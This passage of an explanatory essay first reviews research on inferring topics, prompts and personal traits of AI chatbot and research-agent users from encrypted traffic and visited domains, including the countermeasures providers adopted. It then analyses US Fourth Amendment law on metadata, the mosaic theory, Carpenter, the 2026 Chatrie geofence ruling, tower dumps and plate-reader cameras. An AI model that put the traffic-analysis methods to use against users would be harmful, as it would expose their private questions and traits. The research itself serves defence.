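McDonald and Bar Or themselves urge caution about that projection. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100 per cent to 10.5 per cent when the classifier has to catch half of the target chats instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce that drop, because it equates to more than four false alarms per 10,000 chats. The 100 per cent figure therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a couple of thousand tries, which cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, an eavesdropper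 who caught a fifth of the target chats would have about 50 false alarms for each real one. The experiment also covered only one topic, and a random mix of Quora questions is a poor test of whether a classifier can tell money laundering from tax evasion. On the other hand, the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

Service providers can disguise the pattern by adding random text to each packet, sending several tokens together or inserting dummy packets. On GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect, each method lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, from about 98 to between 93 and 95 per cent. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably makes the attack impractical with present techniques. OpenAI,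 Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Some other companies declined to act or never replied.

A newer test used more topics but fewer questions. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 chats with ten open models by repeating 60 prompts many times. From the encrypted packets, they identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and sorted prompts into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and summarising, with 76.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about 17. These kinds of task are much less private than an illness or a political opinion. The observer also knew all the possible answers in advance, which no real eavesdropper does.

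Running a model on one's own computer avoids sending prompts to a company, but the model's web traffic can still reveal what the user asked. A research agent usually visits 70 to 140 different domains to answer a question, far more than a person would. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) gave language models only the sites an agent contacted and the timing, and asked them to reconstruct the user's question. The reconstructions recovered over 73 per cent of the question's purpose and subject matter, by a similarity measure the team devised. Over several sessions, the models also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, including gender, religion and political ideology.

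Those traits belonged to invented users, whose questions may express their traits more consistently than real people's do. Jeong and colleagues also assumed that the user had no VPN and did not encrypt the look-ups that reveal site names. Under those conditions, the attack still worked when the observer missed 40 per cent of the trail. Decoy questions and limits on which sites the agent visits made it 29 per cent less effective on average.

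### Is metadata less sensitive?

The old assumption that metadata reveals little is often right for a single record. A six-minute call to a clinic could be about an appointment, a bill or a job. But some numbers serve so narrow a purpose that one call reveals nearly as much as a sentence would, as with the hotline for the multiple sclerosis drug. The assumption also fails for records that cover months, which can show where someone sleeps, whom they love and what they are probably being treated for. Courts have given several answers to the separate question of whether the law should treat such a collection differently from the individual records.

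Metadata has some advantages over content for an investigator. People can lie in a message or avoid a subject, but if they ring a cardiologist, the call record still shows the number. Few people write down where they were every night for six months, but a phone company may have it on file. The errors in these studies offer limited protection, because an inference that is wrong a quarter of the time may still be enough to draw closer attention to somebody.

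Content remains much better than metadata at showing what people think and why they act. The volunteer who rang Planned Parenthood may have been arranging an abortion, but the same calls would fit a contraception appointment or a friend's emergency, and one sentence of the conversation with her sister might have settled it. In the clinic example, call records might show that the woman was seeing a cancer specialist, but not that she was frightened or had kept it from Martin. Traffic analysis has the same weakness. Every target question in the Whisper Leak experiment was about the law on money laundering, and a student or a bank's compliance officer could have asked any of them, so an eavesdropper who detected the topic perfectly would still not know who was laundering money.

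There are also reasons to protect communications other than their sensitivity. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen (2019), in *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe*, point out that early postal confidentiality had more to do with merchants' trust in the post than with intimate secrets, and that eighteenth-century French reformers treated it as part of freedom of expression. On that view, confidentiality matters partly because it helps people feel safe using the service. Someone may decide not to call an addiction clinic if they know the phone company will keep a record of the call, even if the record would prove very little.

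## When do many harmless records add up to a search?

Until 2010, American courts judged a collection of records one item at a time, so if a single call record had no protection, ten thousand had none either. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) calls this the sequential approach. If an officer in a flat moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court asks separately whether each act was a search. Police may combine any number of steps that are not themselves searches, and judges used to regard this as good detective work because it is how officers gather enough evidence for a warrant. Under the mosaic theory, collecting many records can be a search even if collecting any one of them is not.

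### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

In 2004 the FBI and local police began investigating Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., for drug dealing. They later got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep, which only he drove. The warrant required them to install it within ten days, in the District of Columbia. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, and followed the Jeep for 28 days, collecting more than 2,000 pages of data. At trial, prosecutors matched the data to Jones's phone calls. He would tell another man that he was ten minutes away, and the Jeep would soon arrive at a house where police later found $850,000 and 97 kilograms of cocaine. The judge sentenced him to life in prison.

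In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the conviction. The main precedent against reversal was *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another. Officers in that case had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and followed it for about 100 miles to a cabin in Wisconsin. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that *Knotts* concerned a single journey, and that the Supreme Court had expressly left open the question of round-the-clock surveillance.

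Ginsburg then considered whether Jones had exposed his movements to the public. Anyone may lawfully follow a car, but Ginsburg thought the test was what a reasonable person expects others to actually do. He relied on a case about a bus passenger, who expects other people to move his bag but not to squeeze it to find out what is inside. He called the chance that a stranger would follow a man everywhere for a month "essentially nil".

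The government could still have argued that each trip was in plain view, so the whole month was too. Ginsburg answered that a collection can reveal things that none of its parts reveals. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but it means something different if she goes to a baby supply shop a few weeks later. Habits and departures from habit also show only over time. His main precedent was a 1989 freedom of information case in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold "rap sheets", which list a person's criminal record, although every entry was already public somewhere. He also borrowed an argument from the government, which often keeps innocuous documents secret because an enemy could piece them together. Kerr named the new doctrine the same day in a post for The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*.

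The full appeals court declined to rehear the case. Chief Judge David Sentelle (2010) dissented, joined by three colleagues, including the future Justice Kavanaugh. He wrote that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". The arithmetic is correct, but pieces of information can reveal more together than they do separately, as the example of the gynaecologist and the baby shop illustrates. His stronger argument was that the Supreme Court had already settled the matter in Knotts, and that a lower court could not revise it.

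### The price of following someone

Ginsburg also relied on cost. Watching somebody continuously for a week would occupy several police officers, whereas another month of GPS tracking costs practically nothing. One agent had testified that they chose GPS because physical surveillance is hard and officers can give themselves away by always using the same vehicle. The government objected that the ruling would also outlaw long surveillance by eye. Ginsburg noted that it could not name an actual example of such surveillance, and he left open whether the ruling would apply to it.

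All nine justices agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had conducted a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, held that attaching the tracker to the Jeep to gather information was a search. That reasoning settled the case without the mosaic theory, but it offers little help with records that police obtain without touching anyone's property.

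Justice Alito, writing for four, thought Scalia had focused on a trivial detail, the attachment of a small object to a car, and neglected the month of tracking. He argued that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. To follow a car for four weeks, police would have needed a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important case could have justified the expense. People could therefore reasonably assume that the police would not do it to them. Alito concluded that brief tracking on public streets was still permissible, but that four weeks was too long for most offences. He said the police had "surely" passed the limit without specifying where it lay, and he thought legislatures were better placed to set detailed rules.

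Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices supported some version of Ginsburg's idea. She thought even short-term tracking could be a problem. She would ask whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". She worried that cheap tracking removes a check on abuse, since limited budgets otherwise keep police from watching everyone. She also suggested reconsidering the third-party doctrine, because people now reveal a great deal to companies through everyday tasks.

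Prosecutors then retried Jones with location records from his phone company instead of the GPS data. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty.

### Which records, for how long, and in what groups?

Kerr pointed out that the three opinions in favour of the theory each used a different test. Ginsburg considered what a stranger might observe, Alito what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor how much the government could learn. All three tests are vague. Alito's, for instance, depends on public beliefs about police methods, which most people know little about.

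Even with an agreed test, judges would have to decide how to count. Suppose they set the limit at seven days of GPS tracking. Kerr imagined a tracker that switches on for one hour a day for 28 days, which could count as 28 days or 28 hours. Police might track a suspect for five days, give up, and track him for three more days a few years later. State and federal agents might each track him for five days. Officers might use GPS for six days, phone location for three, and watch him in person for one. In each of these last three cases, a court could add the periods together or treat them separately. A week of tracking also reveals far more about a man who drives all day than about one who rarely leaves home.

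Another problem is deciding which stage of surveillance counts as the search. Courts have traditionally regulated the collection of information but not its later analysis. Yet Alito wrote about police who "catalogue" movements and Sotomayor about movements that the government has "aggregated", and cataloguing and aggregating both happen after collection. It was unclear whether unread records in a database form a mosaic, or whether a search occurs when a company collects the records for its own purposes and the police only analyse them.

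Warrants also fit poorly here, because they must describe a particular place to search, and a month of somebody's life is not one. Kerr cited a Maryland magistrate who refused a warrant to locate a fugitive by his phone because the fugitive's whereabouts were not themselves evidence of a crime.

Kerr accepted that new technology was upsetting the balance between police and public. He thought courts should respond by ruling that particular acts are always searches, as they did in Katz for listening to phone calls. Otherwise, he predicted, the technology would be obsolete before judges worked out the rules, and legislators would be less willing to write their own.

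He also asked the theory's supporters whether, if enough metadata can become content, a small enough amount of content can become metadata. They do not have to say yes. Even one word of content is protected, and they can hold that a large collection of metadata deserves protection for what it reveals without calling it content.

### Attempts to draw the line

Alito answered the problem of counting by saying that police who are unsure whether they need a warrant can get one. That works when officers plan a long operation in advance, but it helps less when an agency accumulates records for other reasons and later discovers that together they reveal a great deal about a person.

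Scalia had complained that nobody explained why four weeks was too long, and asked about two days of monitoring for a suspected dealer in stolen electronics or six months for a suspected terrorist. But courts do sometimes choose a number. Two years earlier, Scalia's own opinion in *Maryland v. Shatzer* let police resume questioning a suspect who had asked for a lawyer, provided he had been out of custody for 14 days, which Scalia thought was long enough for him to get used to normal life again. Courts could therefore set a somewhat arbitrary limit, though it would not settle how to combine records of different kinds.

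*The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), by the law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron, argues that courts should examine the surveillance technology itself instead of counting records. Courts would consider how much the technology can collect, how easily police can extend it to more people and how much it costs to use. If it makes continuous and indiscriminate monitoring possible, police should need a warrant to use it even briefly. They would probably need one for a GPS tracker but not for a beeper that officers must follow by car. This approach resembles Kerr's preference for rules about particular acts, although he rejected the mosaic theory and Gray and Citron wanted to protect the interest behind it. The difficulty is that police would need a warrant for a powerful tool even when they use it to collect very little.

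Steven Bellovin, one of the computer scientists who thought the line between content and metadata had collapsed, tried to answer Scalia with measurements. In *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), he, the law professor Renée Hutchins and two colleagues proposed that records become a mosaic when software can use them to deduce, with enough accuracy, facts that police have not directly observed.

One research team, relying on experiments with phone data, favoured limiting location tracking to about a week. In a competition run by Nokia, researchers used location histories to estimate people's gender, marital status, age and occupation. In other research, software became much better at identifying a person's partner after five days of data. Its accuracy at guessing ethnicity barely changed for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks. Part of the reason for the one-week limit, according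 to Columbia Engineering's *Using Computers to Influence the Law*, is that weekend movements are also fairly regular, so seven days are enough for a remarkably full picture.

The results support the claims that duration matters and that accuracy sometimes rises in steps rather than smoothly, but they don't support one universal limit. The steps come at different times for different facts, and someone still has to decide how accurate an inference must be before it counts. The proposal suits Sotomayor's test much better than Alito's, because an algorithm can be used to estimate what a week of data reveals, but not what people expect the police to do. Bellovin mentioned in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a blog post about the work, that Kerr had criticised the work.

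### The phone records of a whole country

The NSA's bulk telephone programme raised the same issues on a far larger scale. From 2006 a secret court ordered major phone companies to hand over call records every day under section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the agency kept them for five years. Analysts could search the database only by starting from a number with suspected links to terrorism, and in 2012 they used fewer than 300. The programme made Kerr's puzzle about collection and analysis a practical question, because the government had gathered records about millions of people and looked at a small fraction of them.

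In December 2013, two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about the NSA's phone-records programme. In *Klayman v. Obama*, Judge Richard Leon in Washington found the programme probably an unconstitutional search. In *Smith v. Maryland*, he noted, police had recorded one man's calls for a short time, whereas this programme kept a five-year database about nearly everybody, using technology he called "almost-Orwellian". He ordered the government to stop collecting the plaintiffs' records but suspended the order during the appeal. Eleven days later, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, Judge William Pauley in New York dismissed a similar case. He reasoned, as Sentelle had, that if *Smith* leaves call records unprotected, collecting a vast number of them is still not a search.

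The appeals courts avoided the constitutional question. In May 2015 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section allowed the government to demand material relevant to an investigation, and the judges did not accept that this covered the records of everybody's calls. In August the appeals court in Washington set aside Leon's order because the plaintiffs had not shown it was likely enough that the NSA held their records.

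Congress had meanwhile passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, which ended bulk collection under section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could get records up to two steps away from a specific target if a court approved. The Act is mild evidence against Kerr's worry that judicial rulings on mosaics would discourage legislation, although section 215 was due for renewal anyway. The new limits still allowed collection on a large scale. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets and received more than 534 million call records, counting duplicates. It suspended the programme after technical problems, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

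Later that year the Ninth Circuit considered the old programme in *United States v. Moalin*. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had gone to prison for helping to send $10,900 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, and officials had publicly cited his case as a success for bulk collection. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the collection had broken the surveillance statute and might well have been unconstitutional. She thought Smith did not apply, because the NSA had gathered records daily for years and could analyse one person's calls alongside millions of others. The court upheld the convictions because it found that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. No appeals court has held that bulk collection of phone records is a search.

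### Seven days of a phone's movements

Timothy Carpenter's case concerned a smaller set of records. Police investigating robberies of electronics shops in and around Detroit got his location records from two phone companies, using court orders that required less than probable cause. A phone generates such a record when it connects to a cell tower. One company produced 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day. Prosecutors used them to place Carpenter near four of the robberies.

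In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining Carpenter's phone location records was a search and that police generally need a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts started from the two concurrences in *Jones* and wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements. A phone is more revealing than a car because it goes indoors with its owner. Phone companies also record everyone's location, so police can reconstruct the past movements of someone they did not suspect at the time. Roberts also returned to Ginsburg's and Alito's points about cost, since officers could now get these records cheaply with a few clicks.

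Roberts refused to apply the third-party doctrine because of the "deeply revealing nature" of the records, their depth, breadth and comprehensive reach, and the "inescapable and automatic" way companies collect them. Carpenter had not chosen to share his location in any ordinary sense, because a phone is practically necessary and produces the records whenever it is on. Lower courts have since weighed these features when considering other kinds of data.

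Roberts said the decision did not disturb *Smith* or *Miller*, or call security cameras into question. It also did not cover live tracking, national security collection, or "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular mast during a set period. It covered requests for seven days or more and reserved judgment on shorter ones. The seven-day figure came from the smaller of the two court orders, which had asked for seven days of records but produced only two. Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* Roberts quoted, dissented because he thought ordering a company to hand over its own records was not a search. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to set any minimum period for phone location data, partly because of counting puzzles much like Kerr's.

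### Can an inference be a search?

The government also argued that Carpenter's records were too vague to invade his privacy. They placed him only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, so investigators had to infer his connection to a shop. Roberts answered that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search".

The phrase comes from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon, found that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, and concluded that somebody was growing marijuana under lamps. The dissenting justices stressed that the agents had measured only heat on the outside of the building and deduced the rest. Scalia, writing for the majority, thought this made no difference, because the Court had already found a search in an earlier case where police inferred from a beeper's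 signal that a can of ether was inside a home.

Under this principle, the government cannot excuse an act of surveillance by pointing out that somebody had to interpret the results, but the interpretation does not itself become a search. Scalia wrote in a footnote that *Kyllo* was about measuring heat, not "allegedly unlawful inferencing". Neither *Kyllo* nor *Carpenter* clearly limits what police may deduce from records they obtained lawfully and without a search.

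The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, took the principle furthest in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). In 2020 a contractor flew planes over Baltimore in daylight, photographing about 90 per cent of the city every second. Each person appeared as a single pixel. Analysts could follow a pixel backwards and forwards in time from a crime scene, then compare its path with data from street cameras and number-plate readers.

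The police argued that people appeared in the images as dots nobody could recognise, and that analysts lost track of them at night. The court held by eight votes to seven that using the images was a search, because police could deduce all of a person's movements from them. Chief Judge Gregory wrote that people's movements are so habitual that a few points are usually enough to identify them, which is consistent with the experiments on location records. He also took into account the other sources that police could combine with the images. This partly answers Kerr's question about combining methods, at least where one source covers most of a city.

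### When software does the assembling

Ginsburg thought camera surveillance was not comparable to GPS tracking, partly because police would need a great many people to piece the photographs together. Software can now do much of that work, which affects the versions of the mosaic theory differently.

Under both Sotomayor's version and the limit that Bellovin and colleagues proposed, protection should begin sooner as software improves, because the government can learn more from fewer records. A file could even become a mosaic without anybody adding to it, because a better model came out. Bellovin and colleagues anticipated this and argued that the rules should allow for future algorithms running on old data. But an officer who collects a week of records today cannot easily know what a model will be able to deduce from them in three years.

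Alito's version could also reduce privacy protection. He admitted in *Jones* that technology can change people's expectations, and that the public may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable. If everyone knows that police can ask a model to reconstruct anyone's routine, the expectation that they won't may weaken. *Carpenter* guards against this to some extent, since Roberts measured privacy by what people could keep from the government before the technology existed.

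Kerr's question about stages matters most when the records come from many places. Suppose the woman who phoned the clinic lives in a town where the police hold number-plate readings and have bought shopping records from a data broker. An officer asks a model whether she is ill, and it connects three trips past a hospital with the purchase of a wig and a change in when she drives to work. In Carpenter and the Baltimore case, the search took place when police gained access to a large body of location data, but here they hold only a few scattered records and obtained each without a warrant. Ginsburg's reasoning gives the woman an argument, because no stranger would have noticed all those things and connected them. But to win, she would probably have to persuade a court that the deduction itself was a search, and no court appears to have held that.

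## How far does the 2026 ruling on phone location reach?

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search when they obtained two hours of location records about each of a few strangers, as it had in *Carpenter*, where the police asked for a week or more of one man's records. The police had a suspect in *Carpenter* but not in *Chatrie*.

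### A robbery and nineteen phones

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. He threatened her family, drew a gun, forced the manager to open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a mobile phone. The police could find out nothing more, so on 14 June they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time.

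They sent it to Google, whose Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had switched the feature on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It had worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement to handle them.

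| Step | What Google handed over | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations, without names, inside a circle of 150 metres' radius around the credit union, from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Locations, still without names, inside and outside the circle, from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

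The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. A Fourth Circuit panel found that no search had taken place, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed his data to Google. The full court reheard the case, split seven to seven on that question, and upheld the result in a single sentence.

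### No free hours

Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of where their phones have been. She saw Location History as a more intrusive version of the records in *Carpenter*, with about seven times as many readings a day and far greater precision. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons.

The government mainly argued that two hours of location data reveal very little. A single stop at a doctor's office, it said, does not show why the patient went. Kagan answered that one visit to an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer is private enough on its own, and that police can use a geofence to pick such a place, or a gun show or a political rally, and see who was there.

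She also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment starts to apply only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. Police who can pick any two hours from a complete record lose little by taking only two, and she thought this choice was more a convenience for the government than a limit on its power. If six hours of data did not count as a search, an officer might also be able to ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

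At the hearing, the government's lawyer weakened its case by accepting that tracking somebody into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search. The lawyer pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home, but Kagan replied that an officer cannot know in advance what surveillance will turn up, so its legality cannot depend on the result.

### Using a phone is not sharing

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Phones create cell-tower records automatically, but Chatrie had to switch Location History on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan thought this choice meant little. Google prompted users repeatedly and warned owners of Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record users' locations, or that the police might get the results.

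She was also unwilling to let constitutional protection depend on a product's popularity. The government's lawyer had said the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of account holders used the feature. A test based on popularity would leave users and police guessing about every new app. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photo, requires some choice to opt in. Kagan concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

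Read literally, that phrase would overrule *Smith v. Maryland*, since making a call is one of the most ordinary uses of a phone. But Kagan left both older cases standing and repeated *Carpenter*'s description of dialled numbers and bank records as "limited types of personal information".

Kagan's comparison of Location History with other files matters more for the line between metadata and content. She wrote that people use Location History as a journal, to check which restaurant they went to or how far they walked, and that they can edit it. It therefore resembles emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. A list of times and coordinates is metadata by any traditional definition, but Kagan grouped it with these files without asking whether it was content. She asked how much the records reveal and whether the user really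 meant to share them. The old classification no longer decides whether police need a warrant, at least for records of a phone's movements.

### Has the Court absorbed the mosaic theory or dropped it?

The mosaic theory holds that collecting a little data may not be a search even when collecting a lot of it is. Kagan denied that the Fourth Amendment ever works that way. Alito's opinion in *Jones*, which would have allowed brief tracking on public streets, was one of the theory's main supports, and he drew the same distinction in dissent in 2026.

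But Kagan protected even two hours of location data because the database behind them holds everything. She called it a "virtual panopticon", a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. On this view, Google had already assembled the mosaic, and the police conduct a search when they take any piece of it. The mosaic theory helps courts decide which kinds of record deserve protection, and they then don't need to count how many days of records the police took.

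This is close to Gray and Citron's proposal that courts should look at what a surveillance technology can do. It also produces the sort of rule Orin Kerr wanted when he criticised the mosaic theory in 2012, under which a particular act is always a search. Kerr supported the government in this case because Chatrie had opted in, but in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) he urged the Court not to rely on the short period the data covered or on the absence of names at the early stages.

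The ruling helps someone much less if their records are scattered, like the woman whose shopping and driving let a model guess that she was ill. No company had put those facts in one place, and most of them are not phone location data. She would still have to rely on the mosaic theory in its original form, and a government lawyer could now quote Kagan against her.

### Gorsuch's property route

Gorsuch would abandon the test of reasonable expectations, because he thinks judges have no good way of knowing what people expect or ought to expect. He asked instead whether the records were among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the Amendment's terms, and concluded that they were effects, meaning personal property. Google's terms called the data "your information", Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, Google had promised to guard it against unauthorised access, and Virginia's computer crime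 law treats data as property. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car.

Gorsuch found that a search occurred twice, when the government made Google look through Chatrie's data and when officers examined the results. His approach could protect a good deal of stored content, but it depends on contracts and state laws. A company might weaken its customers' constitutional rights by rewriting its terms to claim their data, although Gorsuch doesn't require customers to have full ownership.

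### The dissents

Justice Alito objected that the Court should not have decided the case. The good-faith exception would almost certainly save Chatrie's conviction, and Google had since moved Location History to users' own devices, so it could no longer answer this kind of warrant. On the merits, he thought Chatrie had given Google his location for Google's own business use, just as Miller had given his bank his cheques. He would have confined *Carpenter* to long, comprehensive records that people cannot avoid creating.

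Part of Alito's argument concerns derived data. Google used Chatrie's files to generate a spreadsheet of where he and others had been, and did not hand over the files themselves. Alito argued that a man may own his diary but does not own the historical facts in it, so police could ask a proofreader whether the diary put him at the credit union. If courts accepted this, the government could avoid the Fourth Amendment by asking for a summary of a protected file. The majority's rule excludes this argument, at least for location, because it covers the information as well as the file. Gorsuch's approach also answers it, because he treats the forced look through the data as a search, whatever form the output takes.

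Alito's hardest question was why location records deserve protection and bank records do not. Card payments can show a person's donations, psychiatrist and favourite bars, and few people can manage without a card. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and payments on Venmo, a money-transfer app. No other justice joined that passage. Justice Thomas joined only the argument that the Court should not have taken the case. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and was willing to hear the appeal, but she agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in "public movements that he voluntarily disclosed to Google".

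### What the Fourth Circuit still has to decide

The Supreme Court left open whether this warrant was valid at each of its three steps, and whether the good-faith exception still applies. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant told officers only to "attempt to narrow down" the list, without criteria, and no magistrate reviewed their choices. Officers asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Even among the nine they settled on, three had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. In his brief, Kerr defended the first step as sufficiently limited in time and space but called the second unclear.

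The Fourth Circuit had scheduled a hearing by late October, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the court to find the warrant too broad. The court's decision also matters for companies other than Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect customers' precise locations. A police request for those records now seems to be a search, but nobody knows whether a warrant covering everyone near a crime scene can be valid.

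### Cell towers

A tower dump, which lists the phones that used a particular cell tower, is the technique most similar to a geofence warrant. The Supreme Court expressly declined to rule on tower dumps in *Carpenter*. Berkman (2026) reports in *'Cell tower dump' required a warrant, federal judge rules* that even before *Chatrie*, one federal judge held that a tower dump after an armed robbery was a search, but upheld the warrants as specific enough.

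On 5 August 2026, Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, went much further and held that no warrant can authorise a tower dump. The government was investigating gang crimes over 14 months. After a magistrate judge refused its first applications, the government asked only for records from six places over two days, covering 10 to 30 minutes at each, and only for phones that had connected to at least two of the towers.

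Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes Reeves's reasoning. He cited *Chatrie* for the point that obtaining tower records can be a search even if they cover only a short period. The government argued that tower records are less precise than Google's, but Reeves thought such searches harmed privacy at any precision because they can place people inside buildings.

He then applied a 2024 decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, which had held geofence warrants unconstitutional. Police would need probable cause for every phone on the list, and they had it for none. The two-tower filter did not help, because the phone companies would have to search all their records to apply it. Reeves wrote that the government may not have "an entire haystack because it may contain a needle".

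The Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas and six Midwestern states, accepted much the same kind of showing in 2021, and district judges still disagree on whether a tower dump is a search at all. Arnold & Porter saw no clear route to an appeal because the case had no defendant, but the Justice Department appealed anyway on 3 September (Yona 2026, *Feds Swing for (Geo)Fences With Fifth Circuit Appeal for Tower Dump Data*). Much therefore depends on the question Kagan left open. Where judges follow the Fifth Circuit, ruling that a technique searches everyone in an area effectively bans it, while elsewhere such a ruling may only mean more paperwork.

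### Number-plate readers

Flock Safety sells police forces networks of roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and store their number plates in a searchable database. A week and a half after *Chatrie*, Flock's head of litigation argued in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* (Goldsticker, 2026) that the ruling helps such systems. He has an interest in that conclusion, but he has a point. Kagan distinguished *Knotts*, the beeper case, partly because that surveillance took place on public roads. Flock's cameras also photograph cars on public roads, and only as they pass.

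Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, disagreed on 1 October. A Tulsa County deputy had looked up a Mazda in Flock's database only because it had California plates. He got more than 50 sightings from the previous month, in several states. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely, told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking, and held her until a police dog arrived. Prosecutors charged her with possessing methamphetamine to sell.

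Hill called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence found after the search began (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a police Flock search was unconstitutional mass surveillance*). She relied repeatedly on *Chatrie* (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*). She also found that the deputy had detained Kyle unlawfully, so an appeals court might be able to uphold the result without ruling on the cameras.

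Nearly every other court had ruled the opposite way, including three federal courts in Oklahoma. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) covered another such ruling two weeks before Hill's. In October a California trial court dismissed a challenge to warrantless searches of data from San Jose's nearly 500 cameras. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) says that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group representing the challengers, will appeal. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) argued on 10 November that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional.

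About two weeks later, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had asked him to exclude evidence from a plate database. Lewis relied on the *Knotts* rule about public roads. Sanders (2026) reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis described each record as a "snapshot" of a car at one moment and refused to speculate about what Flock's network might become.

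Both judges can find support in Kagan's opinion, Lewis in her treatment of public roads and Hill in her concern about databases that let police look backwards at anyone. But Kagan's refusal to make the answer depend on quantity is hard to apply to plate readers. If a single sighting were a search, police would need a warrant to check one camera for one stolen car, although an officer writing down plates on the same corner would not. Hill required a warrant only for some plate searches. Judges who want to protect drivers therefore still have to ask, as under the mosaic theory, how many cameras and sightings are too many.

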